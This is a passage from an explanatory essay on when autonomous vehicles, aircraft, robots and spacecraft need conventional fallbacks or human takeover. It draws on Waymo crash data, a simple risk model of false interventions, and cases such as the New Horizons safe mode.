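The team works for Waymo, and the comparison covers surface streets in four US urban areas that the company selected. But it is hard to attribute differences this large to those limitations alone, and the differences are in the most important outcomes other than deaths.

Deaths are still too rare for this comparison. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human-driven traffic would have about 0.7 deaths over the same distance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same 3/n rule to calculate that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as the human average. A large fleet can drive that far in a few years, but a spacecraft programme will never accumulate comparable operating experience.

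Waymo's published safety report describes a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop, backup braking and steering, and separate collision-avoidance systems. The taxis' crash statistics apply to the whole car with all these components, so they also don't show that a learned controller can work without protection. Waymo has removed the driver who must be ready to take over within seconds. Remote staff can help a car interpret an unusual situation, but the car doesn't wait for their help before acting to avoid a collision.

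### When a fallback or a takeover adds risk

People also cause accidents. Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin Labs, which develops an AI pilot, told CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and the figure leaves out accidents that pilots prevented, as the crew did on the flight before the Lion Air crash. A fair comparison would also count prevented accidents, which are much harder to collect data on.

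Every extra handover can also go wrong. Suppose a learned controller would cause p accidents per hour by itself, and its protection detects a share c of the situations that lead to them. The protection also makes f false interventions per hour, and any intervention fails, causing an accident, with probability q. The accident rate with protection is then

p(1 − c) + pcq + fq.

Suppose a machine without protection has one accident per 10,000 hours (p), and the protection catches 99% of would-be accidents (c). If the protection intervenes falsely once every 100 hours (f) and 1 in 100 interventions fails (q), the false interventions alone cause one accident per 10,000 hours, which leaves the machine slightly less safe than it was without protection. If only 1 in 100,000 interventions fails, the same protection cuts the accident rate by about 99%. A less reliable fallback that rarely acts can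 therefore be safer than a more reliable one that acts constantly, but engineers need to know both f and q to compare them.

A human supervisor who has to notice the problem unaided can have a very high q. If supervisors generally missed 28% of failures, like the drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, they would reduce accidents by a factor of less than four. The 28% comes from a single staged event, so it is only an illustration, but it is far higher than one failed rescue in 10,000.

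Relying on a person can also lead designers to remove better protection, as Uber did with the Volvo's emergency braking.

### What each mission needs

Conventional control and human takeover are two requirements with different justifications, so the table separates them. A verified automatic stop or safe mode counts as conventional control there, because such a fallback does not have to be able to finish the task.

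| Mission | Conventional fallback | Person who can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed flight | Necessary on present evidence | Necessary for now, but too slow for the last second before a collision |
| Satellite alone in a stable orbit | A safe idle state or safe mode is enough | Useful within hours or days, for diagnosis and restart |
| Spacecraft close to another | Necessary, with a verified escape path | Often too slow to prevent a collision |
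| Road vehicle | A separate way to brake and stop is necessary | Not necessary for a driverless taxi in a proven area; necessary where the design depends on a driver |
| Factory robot | A safety-rated stop is necessary | Not necessary for steering; people need an emergency stop and must be able to restart the robot |
| Deep-space probe | Necessary | Impossible within seconds; essential over days |

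The case for keeping conventional control and human takeover is strongest in crewed flight. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and landing after several failures may require decisions that no fixed recovery manoeuvre includes. In May 2026 Merlin's system flew a Cessna Caravan from take-off to touchdown with a CNN reporter on board, while a test pilot sat at the controls and authorised its turns. George told CNN that fully pilotless passenger flights are far away. The Air Line Pilots Association, which has an interest in the matter, wants two pilots on every airline flight. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. These are positions and forecasts, supported mostly by the absence of a tested alternative.

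The requirement for conventional control is weaker for a lone satellite. InnoCube had a conventional attitude controller but did not depend on it to stay safe after a safety trip, because the satellite could idle.

Whether a car needs human takeover depends on whether it can reach a safe stop by itself. A car that relies on its driver to resume control must give the driver enough time, and UN Regulation No. 157 requires this of the lane-keeping systems it covers in countries that apply it. A driverless taxi needs a fallback for every situation in its service area, including those where it should not move at all, as the Cruise crash showed. A driverless taxi's success in Phoenix is weak evidence that it would be safe on a snowy mountain road where stopping may be dangerous.

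A factory robot can usually stop within a fraction of a second and stay still, so letting a person steer it would add little. A worker may still notice something the sensors miss, such as a colleague's sleeve caught in the gripper, and can press an emergency stop without knowing how to control the arm.

Human operators can still intervene when a deep-space probe is too far away for real-time takeover. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the Pluto flyby, the main computer on NASA's New Horizons spacecraft became overloaded. The spacecraft automatically switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, yet the team restored normal operations by 7 July and the flyby went ahead. If the same fault had occurred during the closest approach, safe mode would have protected the spacecraft, but the mission would have lost the observations it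 had travelled nine years to make.
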